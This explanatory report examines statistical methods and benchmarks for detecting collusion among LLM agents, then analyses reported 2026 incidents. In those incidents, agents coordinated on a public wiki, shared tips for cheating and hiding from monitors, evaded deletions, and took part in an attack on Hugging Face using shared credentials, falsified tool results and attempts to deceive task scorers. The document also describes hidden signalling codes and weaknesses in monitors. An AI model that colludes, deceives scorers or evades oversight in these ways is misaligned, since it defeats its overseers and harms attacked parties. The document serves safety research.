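In Core, the main part of NARCBench, four agents discuss two options and then vote. The 50 scenarios come from 17 fields, such as law, hiring and medicine. In one, a hospital committee decides which of two patients will receive a liver. The medical evidence slightly favours a teacher, but the hospital's largest benefactor wants a retired executive to have it. Two agents have instructions to argue for the executive on medical grounds without mentioning the benefactor, and they plan in a private channel before all four agents hold three rounds of public discussion. In the control run of the same scenario, every agent has honest instructions. Rose and colleagues kept only the 36 collusion runs in which both colluders voted for their assigned option and their messages showed coordination.

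Two further parts test whether a detector trained on Core works in other settings. Transfer covers six other kinds of teamwork, such as reviewing code with a planted security flaw or writing a news article. In Stego, agents play blackjack, and one counts the cards and secretly tells a partner when to bet more. The two invent a new code before each game and hide it in ordinary table talk. In one game, a complaint about the weather meant that the partner should sit out the next hand.

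### From probe scores to a test of the group

A probe is a small classifier that predicts something about a model from its activations. Rose and colleagues recorded the activations at the end of each agent's public messages and fitted a logistic regression to separate colluders from honest agents. The fitted weights define a direction in activation space, and an agent's score is how far its activations lie along that direction.

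HELIOS then tests the null hypothesis that nobody colludes against the alternative that some unknown subgroup of two or more agents does. A committee of n agents has 2ⁿ − n − 1 such subgroups, which is 11 for four agents. Each subgroup G has its own likelihood ratio:

Λ(G) = P(scores | G colludes) / P(scores | nobody colludes)

There are two common ways to combine these ratios:

generalised likelihood ratio = the largest Λ(G) over all subgroups

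averaged likelihood ratio = Σ w(G) × Λ(G)

The weights w(G) add up to 1. An analyst with no idea who might be colluding can give each of the 11 subgroups a weight of 1/11. If the analyst does not know how much collusion raises the scores, the generalised ratio also uses the size of increase that best fits the data.

Suppose that honest agents' scores have a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, that colluders' scores have mean 2 and the same spread, and that scores are independent. A score of s is then e^(2s − 2) times as likely from a colluder as from an honest agent. One committee has these scores:

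| Agent | Score | Likelihood ratio for this agent |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 | 7.4 |
| B | 1.5 | 2.7 |
| C | 0.5 | 0.37 |
| D | −0.5 | 0.05 |

The ratio for a subgroup is the product of its members' ratios. It is 20 for A and B, 7.4 for A, B and C, 2.7 for A and C, and at most 1 for each of the other eight subgroups. The generalised ratio is the largest of these, 20, while the average over all eleven subgroups with equal weights is 3.0. If the analyst knew that exactly two agents would collude, the average over the six pairs would be about 4.

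The averaged ratio can be used directly in Bayes' rule, with the weights as a prior on who the colluders are, but the generalised ratio can't, because it is calculated for whichever subgroup looks most incriminating once the scores are known. In an honest committee, the ratio for a pair named in advance would reach 20 about 0.7% of the time, while the largest of the 11 ratios would do so about 3% of the time.

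### Why no best test is known

The Neyman–Pearson lemma gives the best test against one fully specified alternative. Here there are many alternatives, and a test that works very well against one may work poorly against another.

The best way to rank committees by suspicion depends on how collusion affects the agents' scores, which the monitor does not know. Two of the statistics that Rose and colleagues tried illustrate this. Peak Suspicion is the highest score in the committee, and Deception Split is the mean of the two highest scores minus the mean of the other two. Under simple assumptions, each is equivalent to a generalised likelihood ratio test, Peak Suspicion for the case where only one member of the coalition has a raised score, and Deception Split for the case where exactly two agents have scores raised by the same amount. Suppose one committee has scores of 3, 0, 0 and 0, and another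 has 1.8, 1.8, 0 and 0. Peak Suspicion ranks the first committee higher (3 against 1.8), but Deception Split ranks the second higher (1.8 against 1.5).

The same difficulty arises over time. A monitor should look at each agent's highest score so far if agents collude rarely but with a strong signal, and add the scores up if they collude constantly with a weak one. Rose and colleagues suspect that no single test is the most powerful in all these cases, but haven't proved it.

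Mohsin and Rahman (2026), in *What Do Collusion Probes Read?*, avoid having to assume a coalition size by adapting scan statistics, which researchers developed to find unusual regions on a map. One of their statistics compares each possible coalition with everyone else and allows for its size:

S(G) = (mean score in G − mean score of the others) / √(1/size of G + 1/number of others)

For the four agents above, S is 1.30 for A alone, 1.75 for A and B, and 1.59 for A, B and C, so the scan selects A and B. Testing every subgroup is unnecessary because the best coalition of a given size always consists of the agents with the highest scores. With 20 agents, there are more than a million subgroups, but 19 comparisons are enough.

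### Results on NARCBench

Rose and colleagues trained probes on Core and applied them unchanged to Transfer and Stego. Within Core, the best statistic reached an AUROC of 1.00 for every model. The table gives three of the five statistics they tested. The third, Activation Alignment, measures how similar the agents' activations are on average and doesn't use a probe.

| Model | Test | Peak Suspicion | Deception Split | Activation Alignment |
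|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | Transfer | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.73 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | Stego | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Qwen3-32B | Transfer | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.48 |
| Qwen3-32B | Stego | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B | Transfer | 0.84 | 0.69 | 0.58 |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B | Stego | 0.98 | 0.87 | 0.76 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Transfer | 0.56 | 0.65 | 0.72 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Stego | 0.74 | 0.40 | 0.99 |

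The best of the five statistics reached at least 0.99 on Stego for every model, but finding the best one requires knowing which games were collusive. An operator who chose Deception Split for GPT-OSS-20B would have done worse than guessing.

At a false-positive rate of 1%, Deception Split caught only 38% of the Transfer collusion by Llama-3.1-70B agents, and no other statistic did better. Activation Alignment caught all of the same model's Stego collusion. With only 36 control runs on Transfer and 20 on Stego, a detector could meet the 1% limit only by raising no false alarms. Zero false alarms in 20 runs is compatible with a true false-positive rate of 14%. Collusion was also harder to detect in larger committees. With two colluders among eight Qwen3-32B agents, the best AUROC on Transfer was 0.64, though Stego collusion remained easy to detect.

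For comparison, Rose and colleagues had language models read the table talk. Oxford Engineering's *How can we tell when AI agents are secretly colluding?* notes that Claude Sonnet 5 flagged every game, a 100% false-positive rate, when told only to look for suspicious behaviour. Given a description of the card-counting scheme, it caught 19 of the 20 collusive games but also flagged 9 of the 20 honest ones. It made no mistakes when given examples of such games. With examples from Core, the kind of data the probes were trained on, it caught 11 of the collusive games and flagged no honest ones.

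A monitor that suspected card counting could also check whether players' bets correlate with the count. The partner's bets had an average correlation of 0.42, and everyone else's had a correlation near zero. With eight hands per game, the correlation in a single game is too noisy to identify most colluding pairs.

### Collusion that nobody instructed

The probes performed much worse on agents that had not been instructed to collude. Rose and colleagues ran the verification game of Shi and colleagues, in which agents can approve each other's work without the required log. At least one agent did so in 229 of 480 episodes. Three of the five statistics did no better than chance at identifying these episodes, and the best, a classifier that uses all the agents' activations, reached an AUROC of 0.73.

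The low scores are ambiguous because approving work without the log may often be a habit that each agent learned separately. In those cases, there was no coalition to detect. Rose and colleagues leave open whether the agents colluded deliberately or just judged badly.

Text may be better evidence here. Mohsin and Rahman tested their own probe on episodes that Shi and colleagues had published, and it scored 0.50. A simple classifier based on word counts scored 0.89 because the agents discussed their plans openly. Rose and colleagues found talk of collusion in only 2 of their 229 episodes, but they searched the agents' justifications and later reflections, not the messages between agents.

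### Testing after every round

A monitor could gain statistical power by combining evidence from several rounds, but repeating an ordinary significance test eventually flags honest agents. If the monitor runs a separate 5% test on each round, the chance of at least one false alarm is 40% after ten rounds (1 − 0.95¹⁰) and 92% after fifty. If each test instead uses all the data so far, the tests share data and the chance grows more slowly. With normally distributed scores, it is about 19% after ten rounds and 32% after fifty.

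The running likelihood ratio of Wald's sequential tests avoids this. It starts at 1, and each round multiplies it by

P(new scores | collusion, earlier rounds) / P(new scores | no collusion, earlier rounds)

If the agents are honest, this factor averages exactly 1. Weighting each possible result by its probability without collusion cancels the denominator and leaves the probabilities under collusion, which add up to 1. The average of the running ratio therefore stays at 1, and a monitor cannot raise it by choosing when to stop. If the monitor stops once the ratio reaches 100, at most 1% of honest committees can get that far, because a larger share would by itself bring the average above 1. This argument explains Ville's inequality and the alarm threshold of 1/α.

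If the coalition is unknown, the monitor can keep a running ratio for each subgroup and average them. Suppose the four agents above repeat their scores of 2.0, 1.5, 0.5 and −0.5 every round. The average is 3.0 after one round, 43 after two and 775 after three, so a monitor with α = 1% raises the alarm in the third round. If it averaged over subgroups within each round and multiplied the results, it would need five rounds, because it would discard the evidence about which agents had looked suspicious before.

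Rose and colleagues write that generalised and averaged ratios both lose the strict guarantee. This seems too pessimistic for averages. If the distribution of honest scores is known and the weights are fixed in advance, a weighted average of running ratios that each have an expected value of 1 for an honest committee also has an expected value of 1. The generalised ratio does lose the guarantee. If colluders' scores were only half a standard deviation above honest ones, and the monitor multiplied together the largest of the 11 ratios from each round, the product for an honest committee would typically pass 100 after about ten rounds.

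Often nobody knows how colluders' scores are distributed. For this case, Rose and colleagues suggest turning each round's p-value into a factor with a formula by Vovk and Wang:

F(p) = (1 − p + p ln p) / (p × (ln p)²)

A p-value of 0.01 multiplies the evidence by 4.5, and a p-value of 0.5 multiplies it by 0.64. If the p-values are valid, F also averages 1 for honest agents. However, such a test usually takes longer to detect collusion than one with a fixed number of rounds.

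Rose and colleagues have not yet tried the method on NARCBench. One difficulty will be that rounds of the same discussion are not independent. An honest but forceful agent might get a high score every round, and a monitor that treated the rounds as independent would count the same quirk as new evidence each time.

### Agents that received the instruction and refused

A likelihood ratio based on probe scores is only as reliable as the probes, and Mohsin and Rahman argue that probes mostly detect whether an agent was told to collude. In NARCBench, every colluder has such an instruction and no honest agent does. Rose and colleagues tried to stop the probes from relying on this difference by putting the instruction only in the colluders' standing instructions and giving all four agents the same final prompt. But a model's activations at the end of a message depend on everything it has read, including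 its standing instructions, so the probes could still detect the instruction to collude.

Mohsin and Rahman added refusers to separate being told to collude from deciding to collude. These agents received the same collusion instruction and private invitation as the colluders, plus a sentence saying that they had decided not to take part. Other agents coordinated in private for honest reasons or openly preferred the colluders' option. The benchmark has 1,476 code reviews and 2,500 committee runs, which are based on the Core scenarios and have three to eight agents each. Qwen3-14B played most of the agents. Mohsin and Rahman identify three pitfalls in how researchers have evaluated collusion monitors.

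A monitor that scores a run after the vote may only be detecting the result. In this benchmark, collusion counts as successful when every colluder votes for the target option, which honest agents rarely choose. A simple rule that flags any run with a vote for the target, without using a model, had an AUROC of 0.990. That rule can't be applied before the vote, and the AUROC of two language models that read the discussion also fell from 0.97 after the vote to 0.67 before it. For their main results, Mohsin and Rahman therefore score every attempt before the vote, including the 59% that failed.

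A more serious pitfall is that a detector may respond to the instruction to collude rather than to collusion. A probe trained with the method of Rose and colleagues gave colluders and refusers similar scores (AUROC 0.46). A version of another published detector, AcMAS, flagged 88% of colluders and 85% of refusers. Mohsin and Rahman then trained a probe with refusers among its honest examples. It separated the two groups perfectly and, at a false-positive rate of 1%, caught 86% of attempts. But when they removed the instruction and the private messages from the text that the model read, the probe's AUROC dropped from 1.00 to 0.61. The probe had apparently learned to recognise text that contained the instruction but no sentence of refusal. It also flagged 59% of the runs in which agents had the instruction but never acted on it.

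Removing text also makes the inputs differ from the probe's training data, which may explain part of the drop. In repetitions with code reviews and two other models, the AUROC without the instruction was between 0.75 and 0.80, so the probe also detects something besides the instruction.

The remaining pitfall is comparing the probe with monitors that read only the public discussion. In 57% of committee attempts, no colluder argued for the target option in public before the vote. Mohsin and Rahman built a classifier that was given the option each agent had supported in every round, and it caught 5% of attempts at a false-positive rate of 1%. The probe's advantage over text monitors therefore comes largely from access to private information. An operator who can read the agents' instructions wouldn't need a probe to find an instruction to collude, but a probe might help if an attacker had inserted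 such an instruction somewhere the operator doesn't look.

### A probe trained on free choices

To look for the decision itself, Mohsin and Rahman gave agents the collusion instruction and told them that taking part was their own choice. They trained a probe on 674 agents that clearly joined and 560 that refused. It can't rely on the instruction, since all of these agents had the same one. The table compares its AUROC with that of the probe trained with refusers:

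| Comparison | Probe trained with refusers | Probe trained on free choices |
|---|---|---|
| Free choice: agents that joined and agents that refused | 0.86 | 0.98 |
| Colluders and refusers | 1.00 | 0.93 |
| Colluders and refusers, with instruction and private messages removed | 0.61 | 0.73 |

The 0.73 is evidence that the activations contain some information about the decision. The 0.98 is less informative because agents that join also write something different in the private channel, so the probe may be detecting that they agreed to a plan. Its worst false alarms were on honest agents that had coordinated in private. The best version caught only 45% of attempts at a false-positive rate of 1%, and more training examples did not help.

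Mohsin and Rahman also removed the instruction and instead trained copies of the model on colluders' replies until the copies pushed for the target option unprompted. The probe trained with refusers separated these agents from copies trained on honest replies with an AUROC of 0.995. It may have detected the acquired goal or only the style of the colluders' replies. The old alarm threshold no longer worked. The probe trained with refusers flagged every collusive run but also 21% of runs with the honest copies, while the free-choice probe flagged no honest runs and only 14% of collusive ones.

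An intervention suggests that colluders use what the probes detect. When Mohsin and Rahman erased the probe's direction from the colluders' activations as they wrote, collusion succeeded in 26% of runs instead of 41%. Erasing a random direction had no such effect. But adding the probe's direction to refusers' activations did not make them collude, so the direction probably represents having a collusive goal more than deciding to act on it.

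### False alarms after rewording

Like Ghanem's proposed detector, a monitor that uses probes can set its threshold from honest runs. The threshold meets its target false-positive rate only if future honest runs resemble the earlier ones. Mohsin and Rahman wrote every instruction in five versions and tested each probe on wordings absent from its training data. Honest agents with extra instructions then scored higher than expected, and the usual threshold no longer met its target rate. Setting the threshold on runs with another unfamiliar wording largely fixed this, giving actual rates of 1.0% for a 1% target and 5.6% for a 5% target.

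The threshold also did not transfer between tasks. A probe trained on committee discussions, with its threshold set for a 1% false-alarm rate there, had a 2.5% false-alarm rate on code reviews. A probe and threshold from code reviews had a 4.0% rate on committee discussions. Both probes still separated colluding from honest runs well on the new task (AUROC of at least 0.966), so an operator would need only honest runs of that task to reset the threshold.

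Ville's inequality has the same weakness because its guarantee depends on a correct null model. If scores are normally distributed and new wording raises honest agents' scores by more than half the gap between honest and colluding agents, an honest agent's ratio tends to grow every round and will eventually cross any threshold.

### What a pair shares

*Multi-Agent Collusion and the J-Space* (Molinari and Bettineschi, 2026) proposes J-PACT (Jacobian Pair Contrast), a detector that needs no labelled examples of collusion. It looks for concepts that two agents share with each other more than with the rest of the group. Because it compares agents within the same run, a topic they all share has little effect on the result.

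J-PACT relies on a technique that translates a model's activations into words the model is disposed to say, even if it never says them. Each agent i gets a weight z for each word, and its weights add up to 1. For agents i and j, the shared weight of a word is

g(i,j) = √(zᵢ × zⱼ)

and the pair's contrast for that word is

r(i,j) = g(i,j) − average g between i or j and the other agents

with negative values set to zero. Suppose the word "mislead" has a weight of 0.09 for agent A, 0.04 for B, 0.01 for C and 0 for D. A and B share 0.06. With the outsiders, A shares 0.03 and 0, and B shares 0.02 and 0, for an average of 0.0125. The contrast is therefore 0.0475. If the word "patient" has a weight of 0.09 for all four agents, its contrast is zero. J-PACT averages the contrasts over words, layers of the model and rounds, and the highest-scoring pair gives the score for the whole run.

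Averaged over four models, J-PACT's AUROC on Core rose from 0.78 with one round of discussion to 0.92 with three. On Stego it rose from 0.88 with one round to 0.99 with seven. The NARCBench probes, which learn from labelled collusion, scored 0.99 on Core and 1.00 on Stego with the same rounds. Molinari and Bettineschi consider J-PACT a sequential detector, but they measured it only after fixed numbers of rounds, and it has no guarantee like Ville's inequality for repeated checks. Averaging over more rounds makes any lasting difference between agents easier to detect, so the improvement doesn't show that the pair's shared plan grew stronger over time.

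When J-PACT flagged a Core run, it correctly separated the colluders from the honest agents 99% of the time, compared with 33% for a random guess. With four agents, however, it can't reliably tell which of the two resulting pairs is colluding. Each pair's outsiders are the members of the other pair, so the calculation subtracts the same average from both.

The method assumes that two honest agents have no more in common with each other than with the other agents. This assumption fails on Transfer, where agents have different jobs and two reviewers naturally share concepts that a programmer does not. J-PACT scored 0.52 there, close to guessing, although it also had only one round of data.

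Colluders in NARCBench share a secret instruction as well as a plan, and J-PACT may be detecting the instruction. The instruction would be a common cause, and two honest agents with the same confidential brief might score equally high. Testing J-PACT on pairs of refusers would help settle this.

Molinari and Bettineschi also looked at the words, using DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Just before replying, 86 of 100 colluders had words for misrepresentation, concealment or remorse among their strongest, compared with 33 when the same agents had honest instructions. This difference is exaggerated because Molinari and Bettineschi chose the word lists partly by looking at which words were common among these colluders. J-PACT does not use the lists.

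Their experiment on the blackjack code gives stronger evidence because it changed the activations directly. In the activations of the partner that reads the signal, they swapped the components for "hot" and "negative", two of the labels for the card count. The partner then read 57% of negative signals as hot, up from 2%. Swapping random words had no such effect. In this model, at least, the activations carried the hidden message that the partner acted on.

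## Agents that coordinated on public websites in 2026

An operator can record its agents' activations, but outsiders usually have only the text the agents left behind. On 4 September 2026 the Nightingale Collective, a group of independent researchers, reported that AI agents had used a little-visited German wiki for programmers as a message board. The group counted about 18,000 posts by agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's. The agents were answering timed research questions in several rounds, and OpenAI had not meant them to write to the public internet.

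### The posts on the German wiki

The programmer Simon Willison lists the main dates. Agents made test edits on 11 May and began posting lists of links on 24 May. A volunteer moderator noticed on 2 June and started to clean up. The agents made about 13,000 edits in the week from 16 June. Counts of the total differ. Nightingale's figure is 18,000 posts and Reuters' is more than 15,000 edits, according to the technology site tbreak.

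The best evidence of coordination is that the agents addressed one another. One post reads "R3 confirmed, urgent status request for next cohort", where R3 is the third round of questions. An agent acting alone has little reason to write this, so it has a far higher likelihood ratio than any pattern in the timing of edits. Agents also shared answers and, according to Fortune (2026), tips for cheating, hacking and hiding from human monitors. Sharing answers to a timed test over a channel that the developers had tried to close fits this report's definition of collusion.

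A message shows only what its author wanted, and agents do not always carry out the plans they write. Evidence of a shared understanding has to come from how other agents respond. On 19 June, agents noticed that the moderator was deleting pages in alphabetical order and began making backup copies with names that started with ZZZ. The matching names are weak evidence, because copies of one model could independently think of the same trick after seeing pages disappear. A warning that one agent posted about the deletions is stronger evidence, because the agent wrote it for others to read. Nightingale's researchers also describe an agent that gave up some of its own performance to pass information to another that had fallen behind.

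Nightingale's researchers do not know whether the agents were in training or under evaluation. Ars Technica's *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (2026) describes the setting as probably an internal test of hacking ability, which does not fit well with research questions. The number of agents is also unknown, because the agents chose the 3,700 names on the posts themselves.

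Anyone can sign a post as an OpenAI agent, so signatures alone don't establish who ran the agents. This matters little for the German wiki, because OpenAI has acknowledged that incident. OpenAI had not acknowledged activity on any other site when Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) appeared. By then, volunteers had traced likely agent activity to at least 14 websites. Most finds consisted of a handful of posts, and the volunteers could not tell which company's agents had written them. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI’s rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say*, likewise describes the agents on the newly found sites only as "seemingly built by OpenAI".

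### A test that could give only one answer

*Quantifying Collusion Among Autonomous LLM Agents* (Murtuza, 2026), a single-author preprint, statistically analyses Nightingale's published data. The data contain 14,591 revisions (saved versions of pages) under 3,102 names, and the main analysis uses 13,692 of these revisions.

Murtuza examined pairs of revisions made to the same page close together in time. If agents coordinate, more of these pairs might come from two different agents than chance would produce. Murtuza estimated the chance level with a permutation test that shuffled the agents' names across revisions 2,000 times. In the first version of the analysis, all 2,286,667 pairs came from different agents (p = 0.0004998).

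The two counts were identical because of an error. Murtuza had reused code that drew a network of contacts between agents, and this code kept only pairs with two different authors. The test then counted how many of the selected pairs had different authors, which was necessarily all of them.

A small example shows why shuffling did not reveal the problem. Suppose a page has four revisions, by agents A, A, B and B in that order. They form six pairs, four of which join an A with a B. If an analyst keeps only those four pairs and then shuffles the order of the agents, two thirds of the possible shuffles produce only two pairs between different agents, so the true order, with four, looks unusually cooperative. If the analyst keeps all six pairs, every shuffle produces four, the same as the true order, so the page contains no evidence of coordination.

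With millions of pairs, almost no shuffle reaches the observed maximum, so the p-value takes its lowest possible value. For a one-sided test with 2,000 shuffles, that is 1/2001, or 0.0004998, which is what Murtuza obtained. The same procedure would have given this result for almost any log with many agents, even if the agents had never read each other's posts.

### The corrected result

In the corrected test, Murtuza selected the pairs without looking at who wrote them. The test used pairs of revisions made less than 24 hours apart by agents with at least five revisions. It left out eight general pages that nearly every visitor edits, such as the front page and a test page. Of the remaining 27,162 pairs, 24,052 (88.55%) came from different agents.

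That share is lower than chance alone would produce. The test covered 606 agents and 6,467 revisions. If every agent had made the same number of revisions, two random revisions would have the same author about 0.15% of the time. That would give about 41 same-agent pairs, but the data contain 3,110. The result is significant in the opposite direction from the first test. Murtuza concludes that the main pattern is single agents working on a page in sessions, often to build up long lists of links.

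The two-sided p-value of 0.0009995 is 2/2001, twice the one-sided minimum. It means only that none of the 2,000 shuffles had so few pairs between different agents. Murtuza repeated the test with other minimum numbers of revisions and found the same p-value each time, but a value at its lower limit can't show whether the pattern became stronger or weaker. The counts are more informative. The last column follows from the published percentages:

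| Agents included | Pairs | From different agents | Same-agent pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 61,784 | 94.37% | about 3,480 |
| At least 3 revisions | 42,362 | 91.96% | about 3,410 |
| At least 5 revisions | 27,162 | 88.55% | 3,110 |
| At least 10 revisions | 9,306 | 78.70% | about 1,980 |
| At least 5 revisions, general pages included | 556,513 | 95.17% | about 26,900 |

The share of pairs between different agents falls as the minimum number of revisions rises, and Murtuza takes this as a sign that busier agents return to their own pages more. Some of the fall is automatic, because an agent with one revision can't form a pair with itself, so excluding such agents removes only pairs between different agents. Limiting the data to agents with at least three revisions removed about 19,400 pairs, only about 70 of them same-agent pairs.

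The bottom row shows how much the result depends on the eight general pages, which supply 95% of all pairs when the test includes them. The number of pairs grows roughly with the square of the number of revisions, and one of these pages, probably the wiki's front page, had 2,327 revisions by 342 agents. Murtuza had good reason to exclude such pages, since agents edit them whether or not they coordinate. But the conversations that Nightingale quotes most took place on the front page, so the corrected test excludes the page where the agents were most likely to meet.

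This statistic could hardly have detected coordination anyway. If 99.85% is expected by chance, coordination can add at most 41 pairs to an expected total of more than 27,000. A single agent that saves ten versions of its own page in an afternoon produces 45 same-agent pairs, enough to offset that increase.

The null model also unrealistically assumes that any agent could have made any revision. An agent that ran for two hours on 17 June could not have edited a page in May. If most agents ran only briefly, their revisions will be close together in time, and some of the clustering will appear whether or not they coordinated. Shuffling names only among revisions from the same hour would remove most of this effect.

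### Relay messages and editing sessions

Murtuza also searched the text of the revisions for messages to other agents. A search for general words such as "message" and "reply" found only 33. After reading a sample of posts, Murtuza added words that these agents used, such as "relay" and "cohort", along with round numbers, signatures and mentions of other names. The new search flagged 4,320 revisions, or 31.6%.

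Murtuza reads both results as true, and the way agents used the pages explains how both can be. Suppose an agent creates a page with its answers and updates it four times in a day, and one other agent adds a reply. The page then has six revisions, which form 15 pairs. Ten of those pairs come from the first agent alone and only five are between the two agents, so the corrected test would count the page as evidence of solitary editing, even though all six revisions are messages. Agents that only read a page and used its answers left no revisions.

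For 73% of the flagged revisions in the preprint, a different agent had made the page's previous revision within the preceding 24 hours. The published percentages imply that this was true of about 57% of the other revisions. Agents posting messages were therefore more likely to be writing on a page that another agent had recently edited, but this may be only because they chose busier pages.

The 31.6% is an estimate of how often agents used certain words. Murtuza checked 132 flagged revisions, and all of them contained at least one of the more telling terms. This confirms that the search finds the words it looks for, but not that each revision was meant for another agent, since an agent might write "confirmed" or "timer" in notes to itself. Murtuza checked only flagged revisions, so the number of messages the search missed is unknown.

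Both results depend on each agent using one name that no other agent used. If one agent used several names, its editing session would look like an exchange between agents. If several agents shared a name, some of the 3,110 same-agent pairs would be conversations between them. Network addresses might have settled this, but the data contain only five distinct addresses, each linked to a single name.

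A better test would use the messages themselves. In 656 revisions, the author mentioned another name with an @ sign. An analyst could check whether the mentioned agent was more likely to post on that page within the next hour than other agents active at the time. The null model would shuffle the recipient among those agents. This would preserve the effects of shared timers and question rounds, which may cause a burst of posts even when no agent is replying to another.

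### Pages that went quiet after deletion

The smallest p-value in the preprint, about 10⁻¹⁰⁷, comes from a comparison of activity before and after the moderator deleted a page. Murtuza matched 3,969 deletions to pages with a known history. On average, these pages had 0.6 fewer revisions in the week after a deletion than in the week before. Murtuza interprets this to mean that deletion discourages further activity more often than it provokes it.

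But edits to many of these pages would have stopped even without the deletions. Every deleted page had at least one revision, the one that created it, and for new pages that revision fell in the week before deletion. An agent that posted answers for one round had no reason to return after the round ended. If 60% of the pages had one revision in the week before deletion and the rest had none, and nobody edited any of them afterwards, the average fall would be 0.6 even if the deletions had no effect. The p-value is tiny because there are many pages, and it does not rule out this explanation.

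The moderator removed pages in alphabetical order, which offers a possible control. For a few days, pages early in the alphabet were gone while similar later ones remained. Comparing pages of the same age in the two groups would show how quickly activity on a page stops without intervention. The comparison would have to end at 19 June, when the agents noticed the order and started choosing names to avoid it.

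The data also link 62 revisions directly to the deletion each one reversed. These revisions were made under 53 names, while a single identity had made all the deletions. As Murtuza acknowledges, this is not collusion in the usual sense. The deletions were a common cause of the restorations, and each agent may have restored a page because it needed the contents.

### Who took part in the attack on Hugging Face

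Unlike the wiki researchers, investigators of the July attack on Hugging Face could compare messages with private records, but they first had to establish whose agents had carried out the attack. OpenAI's technical report describes how they did this on 20 July, four days after Hugging Face disclosed the attack. OpenAI staff found Hugging Face credentials among files in an outside account that OpenAI's agents had used. Hugging Face had already replaced two of these credentials in its own response to the attack, and had also found the name of an OpenAI server and the same outside account. The two companies are very unlikely to have found the same secret credentials by chance, so this evidence is much stronger than a signature on a wiki post.

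For its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, sent two staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research to OpenAI for a total of six days. They had more than 70,000 messages and files from the agents' main message board, and about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' private reasoning. They found that roughly 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to work in isolation had used the board, and about 700 had joined the attack.

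The investigators were at first unsure whether a name on the board always referred to the same agent. A fuller set of transcripts let them trace almost any message to the agent that wrote it, and they concluded that names were usually reliable. On 13 July, however, one agent admitted to accidentally posting as another. Agents then began signing some messages cryptographically, but only 429 messages in the period carried a signature.

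The figures depend on how OpenAI selected the transcripts. METR first received roughly 285 transcripts, which came from a search for signs of the intrusion, so nearly any agent in them would look like an attacker. This resembles Murtuza's selection of pairs. OpenAI later supplied 1,196 transcripts, partly overlapping with the first set, from a search for agents that had used the board. METR reports that over 90% of the 533 agents already active on the board joined the attack. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, and this rate does not show how many of the others would have joined if they had found the board.

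To check whether its data was missing any agents, METR drew 100 messages at random and looked for the transcripts in which agents had written them. It concluded that the agents in its data accounted for well over 95% of the board's activity. But the transcripts were not fully trustworthy, because agents had falsified tool results in at least 96 of them. The falsifications METR saw were only small, obvious tests, but it could not rule out subtler ones.

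Private reasoning also helps separate copying from independent invention. On 9 July an agent created a personal mailbox on the board, and about five hours later another agent did the same. In its reasoning, the second agent described the mailbox as a new convention for dealing with clutter on the board, and METR believes that the two agents had the idea separately. From the messages alone, the second agent would seem to have copied the first. Later an agent looked at another agent's mailbox, wrote in its reasoning that it would use the new convention, and made its own. The board records the same action in all three cases, but only the last is clearly the result of contact.

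### Why the agents joined

These agents asked each other for help, got answers and acted on them, so there was little need to infer an understanding from matching actions. In one case, an agent with little time left gave its notes to a newcomer with the same task. The transcripts show both sides of the exchange, including the first agent's private decision to collaborate and the newcomer's decision to rely on the notes.

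Their motives are harder to establish. METR had AI agents read the transcripts of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour and label the reasons they gave. An agent could have several:

| Apparent reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the program that scored the tasks, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution to the task, or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
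| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the software that the task was about | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

Most of the agents had their own reasons for joining the attack, and these were alike because their tasks were alike. Many had been given tasks that were impossible to complete as intended, and they hoped to learn how to deceive the scorer. They still did not act independently, because they used credentials and methods that others had posted for everyone. Agents can collude for their own reasons, just as members of a cartel join for their own profit.

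Some agents risked their own tasks to gather information for the rest. Courts treat acts against self-interest as a plus factor, but an agent's sacrifice is weaker evidence of loyalty to the group if it thinks it has nothing to lose. Many of these agents already believed that the scorer would fail them. One that agreed to end its run early reasoned, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." The pressure that others put on it to keep its promise is better evidence of an understanding.

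Agents with the same weights did not all make the same decision about joining the attack. About 95% of the agents ran on one internal research model, yet at least one agent recognised the attack as malicious and stayed out. METR also found that agents often acknowledged in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task, though this rarely stopped them.

The labels in the table may be unreliable. METR did not have time to check them closely, and the AI agents that assigned them ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. METR found that this model tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it analyzed. In other parts of the investigation, analysis agents overlooked a large amount of data and invented differences between two datasets. Having people label a sample of the transcripts would show how often the agents' labels are wrong.

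Training may be another common cause. OpenAI had trained the research model to work with other agents, partly during a period when agents were already using an earlier unauthorised message board. OpenAI meant its agents to stay isolated in most settings, but in a fraction of training samples they could delegate work and communicate. An agent might have learned to look for others and to treat their requests as instructions. If so, this could explain why so many joined so quickly, and isolated copies of the model would not show how agents behave without such training.

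Telling these explanations apart requires experiments. The Decoder reports that METR wants investigators to be able to run the models involved, reproduce the behaviour in similar situations and test the effect of removing parts of the training data. One experiment could give fresh copies of the model the same impossible tasks with the original board, an empty board, or the original board without any calls to join the attack. If copies attacked Hugging Face's systems in a simulation as often with an empty board as with the original, the shared task and training would be enough to explain the decision to attack. METR could not run the research model, which OpenAI had deactivated and closed even to its own researchers.

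## Screening ten thousand agent runs

METR's investigators knew that an attack had happened and had to find out which agents took part. An operator monitoring routine work does not know whether any of its runs are collusive. If few are, most alarms will be false even with a good detector.

In a hypothetical deployment of 10,000 runs, each with a group of agents working on a task, some of the agents collude in 10 runs. The operator's detector performs as well as the best probe that Mohsin and Rahman tested on committee discussions, which had 86% recall at a 1% false-positive rate. On average, the detector flags 8.6 of the 10 collusive runs and 99.9 of the 9,990 innocent ones, so only 8% of its flags are correct. With a stricter threshold, the same probe had 70% recall at a 0.1% false-positive rate. At that threshold, the detector would average 7 correct flags and about 10 false ones, so 41%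 of its flags would be correct.

The share of flags that are correct is the detector's precision. If p is the share of runs that are collusive, r the recall and f the false-positive rate, then

precision = r × p / (r × p + f × (1 − p))

This calculation uses Bayes' rule again. A flag's likelihood ratio, r/f, is 86 at the first threshold and 700 at the second.
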